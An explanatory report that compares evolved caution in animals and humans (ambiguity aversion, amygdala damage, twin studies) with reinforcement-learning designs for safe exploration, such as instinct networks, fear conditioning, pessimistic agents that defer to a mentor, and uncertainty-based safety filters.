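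General caution does not easily explain the squirrels' behaviour, because their responses are suited specifically to snakes. But danger from other predators may have helped to preserve it. The biologist Daniel Blumstein proposed that defences against different predators evolve together, so that any remaining predator can maintain them all. The squirrels still had to avoid hawks and other predators after the snakes had gone, whereas the iguanas had almost none to avoid.

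Blumstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in tammar wallabies from Kangaroo Island, off South Australia. Rising seas cut the island off from the mainland about 9,500 years ago, and the wallabies lost their mammal predators but not the eagles that hunted them. The wallabies still became more watchful when they saw a stuffed fox, though not when they heard the sounds of predators. Europeans brought foxes to Australia only in the nineteenth century, so the wallabies' ancestors had never met one. The wallabies may have reacted because a fox looks something like the thylacine, a doglike marsupial that once hunted on the mainland.

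## Whether human fears share a common source

The snails that fled fastest from crayfish also fled fastest from ash, as if each snail had a single level of caution for all dangers. People may be similar. Researchers can look for a common source of human fears more directly, because people can place bets, answer questionnaires and have their brains scanned. One possible source is a dislike of not knowing the odds.

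### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One contains 50 red chips and 50 black ones, and the other contains 100 chips in an unknown mixture of red and black. You win €20 if you draw a red chip. Most people choose the urn with the known mixture, and most still choose it if the prize is for a black chip instead.

No single estimate of what is in the unknown urn can justify avoiding it both when red wins and when black wins. Each choice makes sense if the chance of drawing the winning color is below 50%, but the chances of red and black must add up to 100%. Economists call this preference for known odds over unknown ones ambiguity aversion.

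In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested whether ambiguity aversion extends to losses and to unlikely events. Their 501 participants chose between opaque bags of 100 chips. Each person picked a winning (or losing) colour before learning anything about the task. Not even the experimenters knew what was in the unknown bag, so nobody could rig it. For the 10% bets, the bags could contain ten colours instead of two. Everyone started with €20, so those who faced losses could lose actual money.

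Participants also compared the unknown bag with a series of known bags that offered different chances. These comparisons identified the people who were close to indifferent. They made up 63% to 78% of each group below, and the last column excludes them.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Chose the unknown bag, leaving out near-indifferent people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 15.4% |
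| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 28.0% |

Ellsberg's original bet, an even chance of winning, produced the usual ambiguity aversion, but it was weak. The median participant considered the unknown bag as good as a known 48% chance of winning, which makes the missing information worth about 40 cents. For unlikely gains and for even chances of a loss, most people with a clear preference chose the unknown bag instead.

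Of the bets, the one with an unlikely loss most resembles meeting a strange object, which is probably harmless. With this bet, most participants chose the unknown bag, but most of the 25 with clear preferences avoided it. People therefore don't uniformly dislike uncertainty, and it is unclear whether they dislike it when caution would be most useful.

Some ambiguity aversion may be suspicion of other people. In most of these experiments, somebody else knows what is in the unknown urn, and it is sensible not to bet against someone better informed. Chen removed this imbalance in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* and found that people then preferred the ambiguous bet. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kocher's team also kept the experimenters ignorant of the urn's contents and still found a little aversion to Ellsberg's original bet.

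### Monkeys and unknown odds

Fear of looking foolish doesn't explain why monkeys avoid gambles with unknown odds. Hayden, Heilbronner and Platt (2010), in *Ambiguity Aversion in Rhesus Macaques*, trained four monkeys to choose between gambles for juice, each with a display showing the chances of a large or small drink. Occasionally the experimenters covered part of one display. The monkeys tended to avoid that gamble, even when this meant getting less juice, and avoided it more when more of the display was hidden. People behaved similarly in a nearly identical task.

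The monkeys' aversion faded as they learned what the hidden odds usually were, much as wariness of a new food fades. But the experiment involved only four monkeys gambling for juice, so it can't tell us much about danger. Rhesus monkeys in such experiments also prefer risky rewards to safe ones of similar average value. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, attribute this partly to tiny stakes and rapidly repeated gambles. Outside such tasks, macaques that lack information tend to explore unknown options or look for more information, according to *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains*.

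### An unknown bet and an unknown object

Even a strong, universal ambiguity aversion would differ from general caution. The two generally cautious agents described earlier both put the chance of harm from a new object at 0.005, but one was much less confident in this estimate. An ambiguity-averse agent would be warier when its confidence was low, even though the expected harm was the same. General caution requires only that the estimate of harm starts high.

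Ellsberg's gambler also knows every possible outcome, and the worst is not winning €20. Someone who finds a strange object doesn't know what it can do, but she can walk around it or prod it with a stick, while the gambler has to choose without looking in the bag.

Li, Brannon and Huettel (2015), in *Children do not exhibit ambiguity aversion despite intact familiarity bias*, compared eight- and nine-year-olds with adults aged 19 to 27. Both groups preferred familiar things, but only the adults were averse to unknown odds. A preference for the familiar therefore doesn't depend on an aversion to unknown odds, and experiments with urns, which test that aversion, are poor evidence about evolved caution.

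### Separate circuits for separate dangers

If human fears have a common source, it should show up in the brain. Research on rodents at first seems to rule out such a source. Gross and Canteras (2012) argue in *The many paths to fear* that independent circuits process fear of pain, of predators and of aggressive members of the same species. All three circuits involve the amygdala, but they use different parts of it and lead to different areas of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

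Medical News Today describes an experiment in which Bianca Silva and colleagues exposed mice to an aggressive mouse, a rat (which preys on mice) or a mild foot shock. The mice ran away or froze in every case, but different brain circuits were active. Inferring a common source from behaviour, as researchers did with the snails, is therefore risky. A mouse has only a few ways to escape, so separate circuits may produce the same response.

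Silva, Gross and Gräff (2016), in *The neural circuits of innate fear*, conclude that rodents detect and respond to different threats through mostly separate circuits, but seem to remember them through a shared system that includes the amygdala, hippocampus and cortex. They call the part of this model about hostile members of the same species highly speculative. They also suggest that pain evolved as a universal signal of harm, to help animals avoid things their innate fears do not cover. An animal with these circuits could come to fear a live wire as well as a snake, but only after the wire had hurt it.

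People may have similar circuits. Bertram, Hoffmann Ayala and colleagues (2023), in *Human threat circuits*, scanned the brains of 40 women while they looked at simple shapes. In separate parts of the experiment, some of the shapes signalled a possible electric shock, a video of a leaping bear, or a video of a man approaching with a knife. The researchers analysed responses to the shapes rather than to the shocks or videos, so that the responses would be comparable across threats.

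Activity in the amygdala and hypothalamus differed according to what the women were expecting. For example, expecting the man produced more activity in the right amygdala than expecting either the bear or the shock. But no area responded significantly more to the expected bear than to the expected shock. The differences could also reflect how unpleasant each event was. The researchers had set the shock at 80% of the worst pain each woman would tolerate, and few people would find a video of a bear as unpleasant as that, especially after seeing the same clip many times.

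### A woman without fear of snakes

S.M. is an American woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues describe their attempts to frighten her when she was 44.

S.M. had told researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. But in an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes, stroking its scales and touching its tongue. She asked 15 times whether she could touch a larger and more dangerous one, and staff had to stop her from touching a tarantula. Her fear never rose above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. She reported no fear in a haunted house, where she led a group of strangers through the dark and frightened one of the actors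 by poking them in the head.

Her lack of fear extended to modern dangers. Criminals had held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she recalled feeling angry and upset but not afraid. She did tell the researchers that most people would find their horror films frightening.

Feinstein's team had predicted that danger signals from inside the body would still frighten someone without an amygdala. To test this, they asked S.M. and two other women with similar damage to take one breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly makes people feel as if they are suffocating. All three panicked, gasping and trying to tear off their masks, as the university describes in *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (University of Iowa, 2013). Only three of 12 healthy people panicked. If the patients were no more prone to panic than the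 healthy people, there would be only about a 4% chance that all three would be among the six who panicked. The researchers suggest that the amygdala normally restrains panic.

Before the test, many of the healthy people sweated and their hearts sped up, but the patients stayed calm. The amygdala therefore seems necessary for fearing what is about to happen, though not for panic itself.

S.M.'s case counts against a fear system devoted to ancient dangers, because the same damage left her unafraid of both snakes and guns. It is weaker evidence for general caution, because one blown fuse can disable a smoke alarm and a burglar alarm that have separate sensors. Snakes still fascinated her, so noticing a snake and fearing it must depend partly on different structures.

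Panic in response to carbon dioxide is a good example of hazard-specific caution. The gas builds up in the blood of anyone who is suffocating, and the body responds to it without any learning. Carbon monoxide is at least as deadly, but it does not trigger the same response.

### What twins share

Twin studies address the question by examining why people differ in their fears. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in their fear of snakes than fraternal twins are, genes probably explain some of the variation in that fear. The proportion of the variation that genes explain is called the fear's heritability.

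Researchers test whether the same genes affect different fears by checking whether one twin's fear of snakes predicts the other's fear of heights. Suppose the correlation is 0.15 in identical twins and 0.075 in fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives 0.15, the part of the correlation between the two fears that is due to genes. If the heritabilities are 0.4 for snakes and 0.3 for heights, the correlation between the genetic influences on the two fears is 0.15/√(0.4 × 0.3), or about 0.43. If both fears depend equally on the shared genes, these genes account for 43% of the inherited variation in each fear, and genes specific to that fear account for the other 57%.

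These correlations are invented, but real studies have also found both shared and specific influences. In 1992 the American psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and colleagues studied phobias in 2,163 female twins and estimated heritabilities of 30% to 40%. They found some genetic influences common to all the kinds of phobia and others specific to each. A later study of men estimated heritabilities of 25% to 37% and found a similar mixture. Most of the remaining variation came from experiences that the twins did not share.

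The shared influences may fall into groups. In 2005 John Hettema, Kendler and colleagues analysed several anxiety disorders in more than 5,000 twins. One set of genes mainly affected panic disorder, agoraphobia and generalized anxiety (persistent worry about many things). Another mainly affected phobias of animals and of situations such as heights. If this is right, a person could inherit a tendency to worry without being especially likely to fear snakes.

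Hettema's group had also run the usual conditioning experiment on 173 pairs of twins, using pictures of snakes, spiders, circles and triangles. The heritability of the twins' skin responses was 35% to 45% at each stage of the experiment. One set of genes affected how strongly people responded to the pictures regardless of what they had learned, and another affected the learning itself. There was only tentative evidence that heritability differed between responses to the animals and responses to the shapes.

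Twin studies show that people's fears vary partly together and partly separately. They can't settle whether people inherit a readiness to fear snakes, because heritability measures the causes of differences between people. A readiness that everyone had to the same degree would have a heritability of zero, even if it was entirely genetic.

### Fear of the unknown

The psychologist Steven Reiss argued that most human fears grow out of three fundamental ones: fears of injury, of other people's disapproval and of anxiety itself. In a deliberately provocative review in 2016, the psychologist Nicholas Carleton later proposed that fear of the unknown may be the common source of human fears, including these three. People fear an injury, for instance, partly because they don't know what will follow.

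Psychologists usually study this fear through intolerance of uncertainty, a lasting tendency to find missing information hard to bear. They measure it with a questionnaire on, for example, how much unexpected events upset people. High scores correlate with many anxiety disorders and depression, and Abado and colleagues found that they also correlate with fear of spiders.

Experiments offer some support. In 2016 Archy de Berker and colleagues in London had 45 people play a computer game in which they guessed whether a snake was under a rock and got a painful electric shock whenever one was. Their own reports and their sweating showed that they were most stressed when the outcome was most uncertain, at about a 50% chance of a shock, and less stressed when a shock was certain. The same year, Jayne Morriss and colleagues in Reading found that people who tolerated uncertainty poorly kept responding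 longer to a coloured square after it stopped signalling an unpleasant sound.

But de Berker's players knew what the shock felt like and were uncertain only whether it would come. Their uncertainty was closer to that of Ellsberg's urn than to that of an unknown object. Some fears also persist when very little is uncertain. A person with a spider phobia may be terrified of a dead spider in a sealed jar, and S.M. panicked at a sensation in her own body, not at a lack of information.

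Carleton could reply that even these people don't know what will happen to them next. But that is true of everyone all the time, and the theory is difficult to test if any fear can be traced to some unknown. People who are anxious about many things are also likely to agree on the questionnaires that uncertainty upsets them, so the link with anxiety may be partly built into the questions. Sarah Shihata and colleagues, Carleton among them, acknowledged in 2016 that little was known about how intolerance of uncertainty develops or how it affects behaviour.

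Jos Brosschot and colleagues argue that the stress response is the default, and that people are calm only while they perceive that they are safe. In their view, anxious people are worse at recognising safety, not more afraid of the unknown. This account fits Stussi's finding that people are slow to learn that a threatening picture has become harmless, and it resembles selective habituation in animals. It predicts that anxious people will differ most from others in unfamiliar but safe places.

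### Seeing the world as dangerous

The common source of human fears could also be a belief. *Your worldview might dictate how you perceive neutral faces* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a paper by Nicholas Kerry and Jeremy Clifton in the *Journal of Individual Differences*. Kerry and Clifton study primal world beliefs, which are very general beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe or dangerous.

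In the first of four studies, 457 American adults estimated how common 12 dangers were in the United States, including murders, assaults and bear attacks. Those who saw the world as dangerous tended to overestimate how common these dangers were. Across the studies, such people also judged strangers with neutral expressions to be less trustworthy and more aggressive. A dangerous worldview predicted these judgements better than anxiety or depression did.

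This is broader than Davey's expectancy bias, in which people expect something bad to follow particular animals. Bears are an ancient danger and most modern murders involve modern weapons, yet the same worldview predicted high estimates across the list. Some people may guess high whenever they estimate a frequency, but that would not explain why they distrusted the faces.

Cause and effect are harder to establish. A person who has grown up around violence may reasonably conclude that the world is dangerous, in which case specific experiences produced the general belief. Teaching may contribute too. In a 2021 study mentioned by the University of Pennsylvania, where Clifton works, many parents deliberately tried to give their children negative beliefs about the world. Thinking that bears attack often also differs from fearing them, as S.M.'s stated dislike of snakes shows.

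### Sensitivity and cues

Since fears vary partly together and partly separately, the most plausible models combine shared and specific causes. In one version, specific cues trigger fear, and a shared sensitivity multiplies a person's response to all of them. Suppose that each cue has a fixed strength, a calm person's sensitivity is 0.5, an anxious person's is 2, and people avoid anything for which strength times sensitivity is 2 or more.

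| Cue | Strength | Calm person's response | Anxious person's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Damaged socket | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar umbrella | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Both people avoid the snake, only the anxious one avoids the socket, and neither avoids the umbrella. The model explains why someone unusually afraid of one danger tends to be unusually afraid of others, and why nearly everyone finds snakes more frightening than umbrellas. It also allows for separate circuits that detect different dangers, along with a shared system that affects how strongly people respond to those dangers or how long they remember them.

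General caution might instead add the same amount to every response. If anxiety added 3 to each of the strengths in the table, the anxious person would score 3.1 for the umbrella and avoid it too. Only this version includes a wariness of things just because they are unfamiliar. In the multiplying version, sensitivity makes a difference only when something already looks at least slightly dangerous.

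Most evidence about adults cannot distinguish the two versions, because researchers usually ask about things that are at least somewhat frightening, such as spiders, heights and crime. They would learn more by giving anxious and calm people harmless objects that neither group had ever seen and that resembled nothing dangerous.

The closest thing to such a test is research on children. The American psychologist Jerome Kagan and his colleagues found that some toddlers consistently withdrew from unfamiliar people, rooms and toys, which fits the adding version better. But their later problems are often with people. In 2012 Jacqueline Clauss and Jennifer Blackford combined several studies and estimated that such children had more than seven times the usual odds of developing social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of other people's scrutiny. Their analysis did not cover other phobias, so it does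 not show whether a toddler who backs away from a new toy is also more likely to grow up afraid of snakes.

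## Building fear into learning machines

Engineers can choose what kind of caution an artificial agent starts with, whereas researchers have to infer from behaviour what kind a toddler or a snail inherited. Some engineers have given agents an aversion to particular hazards, and others have designed agents to respond cautiously to anything unfamiliar, so both hypotheses about evolved caution now have counterparts in software.

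Most of these agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number called a reward. At first it acts more or less at random. An algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. For example, the agent learns to stay out of a pit by falling in, losing points and trying again.

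If an error destroys an agent, the agent can't try again. Programmers avoid this problem by training agents in simulations, where they can restart a dead agent repeatedly, but a simulation contains only the dangers that somebody included. Even in a simulation, an agent may learn nothing from dying if the episode ends with a reward of zero and the agent was getting no more than that while alive.

More thorough exploration makes the problem worse. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under a further assumption, an agent guaranteed to end up behaving optimally in any computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated. Such an agent has to keep trying things to be sure it misses nothing good, and eventually one of them is fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut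 and colleagues, 2025) argues that algorithms that try every possible behaviour may be suitable mainly for simulations.

### Evolving an instinct

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, gave simulated agents an instinct that evolved over many generations and stayed fixed during each agent's life. They took the idea from animals. They cite the study of six-month-olds' pupils described earlier as evidence that babies have an inborn fear of snakes and spiders, which overstates what the study found.

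Their agent starts in the middle of a flat square with four forbidden zones and has to reach a goal near one of the corners. Eight range-finders measure how close the zones are. The agent can't see the goal, so it has to find it from its reward, which rises as the agent gets closer. At the start it loses about 0.64 points a step for its distance from the goal, while each step inside a forbidden zone takes away 10 points.

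Two neural networks control the agent. The policy network proposes a move, to which the algorithm adds random noise so that the agent tries new things. The instinct network proposes a move of its own and a number *s* between 0 and 1, which sets how much control the policy network keeps:

final move = *s* × policy's move + (1 − *s*) × instinct's move

Suppose the policy network proposes moving 0.08 units to the right, into a forbidden zone. If the instinct network proposes 0.10 to the left and sets *s* to 0.2, the agent moves 0.064 to the left. (The real agent has a separate *s* for each of the two dimensions.)

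Training consists of one loop inside another:

1. The outer loop creates 480 agents, each with its own instinct network, starting policy network and learning rate.
2. In the inner loop, each agent practises for 2,000 steps on each of the four goals. Reinforcement learning changes its policy network but not its instinct.
3. The agent's score depends on how close it gets to the goals after practising, minus its penalties for entering forbidden zones while it practised.
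4. The best tenth become parents. Their offspring inherit the starting networks with small random changes, but nothing that the parents learned in practice.

An agent that has evolved this way can learn a new goal safely because its ancestors made the mistakes. Each generation takes 3.84 million practice steps, and early generations take many of them in forbidden zones.

Grbic and Risi then compared the evolved agent with several others, averaging over 20 repetitions. A distance score closer to zero is better.

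| Agent | Distance score | Steps in forbidden zones |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved with an instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Evolved without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Not evolved | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| Evolved with an instinct, then instinct removed | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved with an instinct, then policy network replaced with a random one | −13.7 | 33.4 |

Agents that evolved without an instinct avoided the zones just as well as those with one, so the instinct wasn't necessary for safety alone. But the agents without it did not reliably reach the goals, and their distance scores varied widely. The instinct's main benefit was that it let agents learn while staying safe.

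The instinct also depended on the network it had evolved with. When paired with a random policy network, it cut the time in forbidden zones by only a little over half. Grbic and Risi later explained that the instinct had evolved to work with a particular kind of behaviour near hazards.

### The same hazards in a new task

A year later, Grbic and Risi (2021) replaced their evolutionary method with one that took less computation. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, they trained an instinct on a task where mistakes were harmless, then transferred it to tasks where mistakes mattered.

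They first trained a policy network to reach a green cylinder with no hazards present. Then they froze that network, put 24 circular hazard zones in its way and trained an instinct to prevent collisions. The instinct network could now detect which move the policy network was proposing, so it no longer had to rely on a familiar partner. Its reward at each step was

(1 − 100 × *h*) × *m* × *r* × 15

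where *h* is 1 in a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere, *m* is the share of control left to the policy network, and *r* is the agent's progress towards the goal. On safe ground, the instinct network earns most by leaving the policy network alone. In a hazard zone, the first factor drops from 1 to −99. Taken literally, the formula rewards a collision if the agent is moving away from the goal, because *r* is then negative too, but a policy network trained to reach the goal should rarely do that.

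Grbic and Risi paired the trained instinct with an untrained policy network on two new tasks. In one, the agent had to press the correct one of four buttons, with eight hazard zones scattered around. The median training run had 608 collisions, or fewer than one per hundred episodes. A policy network trained on the cylinder task without an instinct collided much more often. The agent with the instinct moved more slowly and earned slightly less reward, and hazards sometimes blocked its path to the button. In the other task, the agent had to cross a grid of hazards and push a box to a target. The agent with the instinct avoided almost all the hazards and typically earned about as much reward as the other agents.

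The instinct therefore kept working when the task changed, but the hazards were always the same kind of circle. The agent had a set of sensors that detected only those circles, so the experiments provide no evidence that the instinct would help with a different kind of hazard.

### A memory of danger

Natural selection can also produce a readiness to learn a fear, as it seems to have done in monkeys. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) built a similar readiness into an agent that learns about a danger from examples, as a child might from a parent's warning.

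They tested it in Sidewalk, a simulation in which an agent has to walk along a pavement to a goal using only what it sees ahead. If the agent steps into the street, the episode ends with no penalty, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets no signal that the street is bad.

The researchers recorded 38 short sequences in which the agent approached the street and 38 in which it moved elsewhere. Each sequence lasted three steps. They used these to train a memory-augmented neural network, which stores examples in a separate memory and compares new ones with them. The fear signal works as follows:

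1. The network condenses the agent's last three views into a list of numbers.
2. It compares this list with those in its memory, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction.
3. From the comparison it calculates a probability *p* that the agent is doing what the dangerous examples show.
4. If *p* is above a threshold, the agent loses points in proportion to *p*. Otherwise it loses nothing.

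If the full penalty is 1 point and *p* is 0.7, the agent loses 0.7 points when the threshold is 0.6 and nothing when it is 0.95. A low threshold therefore makes the agent react to anything that even slightly resembles the examples.

The same group published a successor in May 2026, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with 26 examples of danger. Each study trained every kind of agent five times. These are the average lengths of an episode, which could last at most 150 steps:

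| Agent | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| No fear signal | 115.1 | 116.9 |
| Fear of single images, no threshold | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| Fear signal, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 126.4 |
| Fear signal, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 142.2 |
| Fear signal, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 133.8 |

With the middle threshold, agents with a fear signal lasted about a fifth longer than agents without one. But an agent that never went anywhere would last the full 150 steps, and the agents with the fear signal almost never reached the goal. In 2025 their average reward for reaching it was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.77 for a method that starts from a ready-made good policy. The 2025 abstract says the agent can solve such environments, but the 2026 paper acknowledges that it does not solve Sidewalk.

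The agents that feared single images died sooner than agents with no fear. Without a threshold, they lost points at every step wherever they were, about half a point on average in 2025. They would have lost about 73 points by staying alive for 150 steps, while walking into the street brought no further loss. A fear that never switches off can therefore make a fatal action the best way to stop losing points.

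Sanchez and colleagues compare a low threshold to generalized anxiety disorder, in which people may come to associate danger with irrelevant details. The comparison is loose, because they expected the lowest threshold to produce the longest episodes, but the middle one did in both studies.

The 2026 paper also tested the method in a car-racing simulation where touching the grass ended the episode without a penalty. Cars trained to fear leaving the road lasted 18 to 25 steps, fewer than the 33 steps of cars with no fear signal. Cars rewarded instead for resembling examples of mid-lane driving lasted 81 to 88 steps, though they earned less from the track itself. Sanchez and colleagues argue that avoidance doesn't suit a task in which the car must stay on the road. The constant penalties may also have favored short episodes again.

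The stored fear can't be extinguished, although rewards can eventually outweigh it. Even with the signal, the agents had to die repeatedly in training to learn to avoid the street, so the method does not yet let an agent learn from warnings alone.

### Assuming the worst

An instinct or a stored memory protects against known hazards. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) present an agent meant to avoid disasters that its designers can't describe.

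The agent considers many models of how the world works and gives each a weight, its probability given everything the agent has observed. It takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a chosen number β, between 0 and 1. Then it picks the policy that does best in the worst of those models. In symbols, it chooses the policy π that maximises

min *V*(π, ν), over all models ν in the selected set

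where *V*(π, ν) is the reward it expects from policy π if model ν is true, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the agent comes across an unfamiliar lever and has three models of it.

| Model | Weight | Value of pulling | Value of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Useless and a little harmful | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fatal | 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximised its average reward would pull the lever, because the average value of pulling is 0.83. The pessimistic agent also pulls it if β is 0.85, since the first model alone has enough weight. If β is 0.95, the agent has to consider the second model too, where pulling is worth only 0.3, so it doesn't pull. Unlike Nesse's impala, the pessimistic agent doesn't weigh how likely the harm is against how bad it would be, because a model's exact probability makes no difference once the model is in the set.

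This agent would never discover that most levers are useful, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, such as a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent estimates how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose the action if that estimate is better than its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

### What pessimism guarantees

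The main safety result concerns any event *E* that has never happened. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the one to make *E* happen for the first time. More precisely,

P(the agent never causes *E* first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the weight the agent initially gives the true model of the world. The number *c* comes from a second model that is identical to the true one until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. It is the initial weight of this doomsday model divided by *w*.

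The proof uses the fact that, until *E* happens, every observation supports the true model and the doomsday model equally, so their relative weights stay the same. If β is high enough, the doomsday model is probably always in the set the agent considers. Any action that would cause *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

The designers don't need to know what *E* is, but the guarantee can require extreme pessimism. Suppose *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001. To be 99% sure that the agent won't cause *E*, β must be at least 0.9999999. With β at 0.99, the formula gives a lower bound of −999 on the probability, which guarantees nothing. Letting the mentor act for a long time first would help, because the true model would gain weight. If *w* rose to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

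The guarantee also requires the true model to be among those the agent considers. A computer must be able to check, within the limits set for those models, whether *E* has happened, and the agent's actual rewards must always stay above some positive minimum. The mentor can still cause *E*, so people must trust the mentor not to. No computer could carry out the calculations except with very simple sets of models.

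A pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor's choices. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who flips a coin to choose between two actions, although one gives twice the reward of the other. The agent eventually picks the better action more than half the time, because both actions are familiar. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor falls towards zero.

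They can't say how long this takes. A comment on Cohen's Alignment Forum post about the design notes his concern that an agent with a β high enough to be safe may always defer, which would make it useless. Even a less extreme agent gives up a lot of exploration. The theorem applies to every unprecedented event, including the discovery of a cure, so the agent will usually leave the first attempt at anything new to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter point to the result about curious agents as the other side of this trade-off, since an agent that explores enough to guarantee optimal behaviour in every environment can't be safe.

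### Caution from disagreement

An ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data from different starting points, is a practical substitute for a huge set of models. The networks' outputs tend to be similar for familiar inputs and to differ for unfamiliar ones. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) used 2,000 networks to test whether an agent could work out for itself how to act cautiously. A revised version appeared in a journal in October 2025.

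Their agent saw handwritten digits and earned 1 point for naming each one correctly. It could instead choose an eleventh action, "ask for help", which always earned 0.25 points. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothes. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help with less than 2% of them. The most cautious agent repeatedly drew 20 networks and adjusted its choice to suit whichever predicted the lowest reward. It asked for help with 89% of clothes and 68% of letters when it considered each picture separately, but with only about 2% of new digits. The letters it didn't ask about tended to look like digits, such as *o* and *s*.

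This caution disappeared when the networks trained on only 1% of the digits, because that was too few to learn that asking for help was reliably worthwhile. An agent has to know of a safe alternative before it can be wary of the unfamiliar.

In a driving game, the researchers put obstacles only in the ditches during training, then placed some on the road. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. The cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some networks in the ensemble predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one in a ditch. Only the obstacles' location was new, so this didn't test the agents' response to an entirely new danger.

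Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, come closer to one. They describe a simulated car that must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but whose training data never shows it entering the rectangle. The car's world model predicts that a car entering the rectangle would jump to a safe place, so a safety filter that relies on these predictions won't stop it. Seo and colleagues therefore treat a state as a failure if it is a known failure or if an ensemble's predictions about it disagree by more than a threshold.

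They set the threshold so that the filter accepts a chosen share of familiar situations, such as 95%. This limits false alarms about familiar situations, but not about harmless new ones. In simulations and in experiments with a real robot arm, including one in which it played the block-stacking game Jenga, they found that the filter steered the robot away from both known and unseen failures.

### A robot and a live wire

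Suppose engineers train a robot to avoid holes in the floor, and it then meets the bare live wire from the start of this report. Nothing like the wire was in its training. The designs would probably respond as follows:

| Design | Response to the wire | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Instinct network | Touches it | Experiments with new tasks but the same hazards |
| Fear memory | Touches it, unless approaching it resembles a stored example | Experiments with the hazard in the examples |
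| Pessimistic agent | Probably leaves the decision to its mentor | Mathematical proof |
| Cautious ensemble | Avoids it or asks for help if the networks disagree enough | Experiments with unfamiliar pictures and misplaced obstacles |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | Avoids it if the predictions disagree enough | Experiments with unseen failures |

Each design would probably treat a harmless piece of equally unfamiliar tubing the same way it treats the wire. The instinct network would get a shock from the wire, and the pessimistic agent would bother its mentor about the tubing. Which mistake is worse depends on how often new things are dangerous, as it did for the two agents and the socket.

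This comparison rests mostly on argument rather than experiment. Nobody seems to have tested an instinct network and a pessimistic agent on the same new hazard, and the full pessimistic agent is too demanding to run in any realistic world. An older study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019), comes closest to a direct comparison, though it used a familiar danger. Agents were trained to cross small grids containing a square of lava, then tested on new layouts. One method used a classifier to block moves it recognised as dangerous, and another averaged the predictions of nine networks. Both reduced deaths, but the classifier sometimes blocked so many moves that the agent failed to finish.

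In CoinRun, a harder game in which agents jump over lava, averaging five agents did not significantly reduce deaths. An agent that jumps badly can't save itself in mid-air, so a warning has to come several steps early. Disagreement among the five helped predict a death one step ahead, but was less useful ten steps ahead. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such warnings to call for human help, but the help would have to arrive before the agent jumped.

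To compare hazard-specific fear with general caution fairly, experimenters could train an agent of each kind around holes, then assign each one jobs in a room containing live wires and harmless tubing. They would need to count the jobs each agent left undone as well as the shocks it received, since an agent that refused to enter the room would receive no shocks.

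## What a changed environment does to caution copied into AI

A robot that has learned to avoid holes and then meets live wires illustrates an objection to copying evolved caution into AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Evolved fears respond to cues that accompanied danger in our ancestors' world, such as a snake's shape.
2. AI systems meet hazards that lack those cues. Deleting the only copy of a database is irreversible, but nothing about the command looks or sounds threatening.
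3. A caution copied from evolved fear would respond only to the cues that came with it.
4. The copy would therefore miss the hazards that matter most for AI.

### How well the premises hold

Evolved caution depends only partly on ancestral cues. Cook and Mineka's monkeys fit an ancestral-cue account fairly well, since they learned to fear toy snakes but not flowers. But Deecke's seals dived at the calls of whales they had never met, and babies become careful at edges by practising crawling. An AI with caution copied from the seals or the babies could respond to some new hazards.

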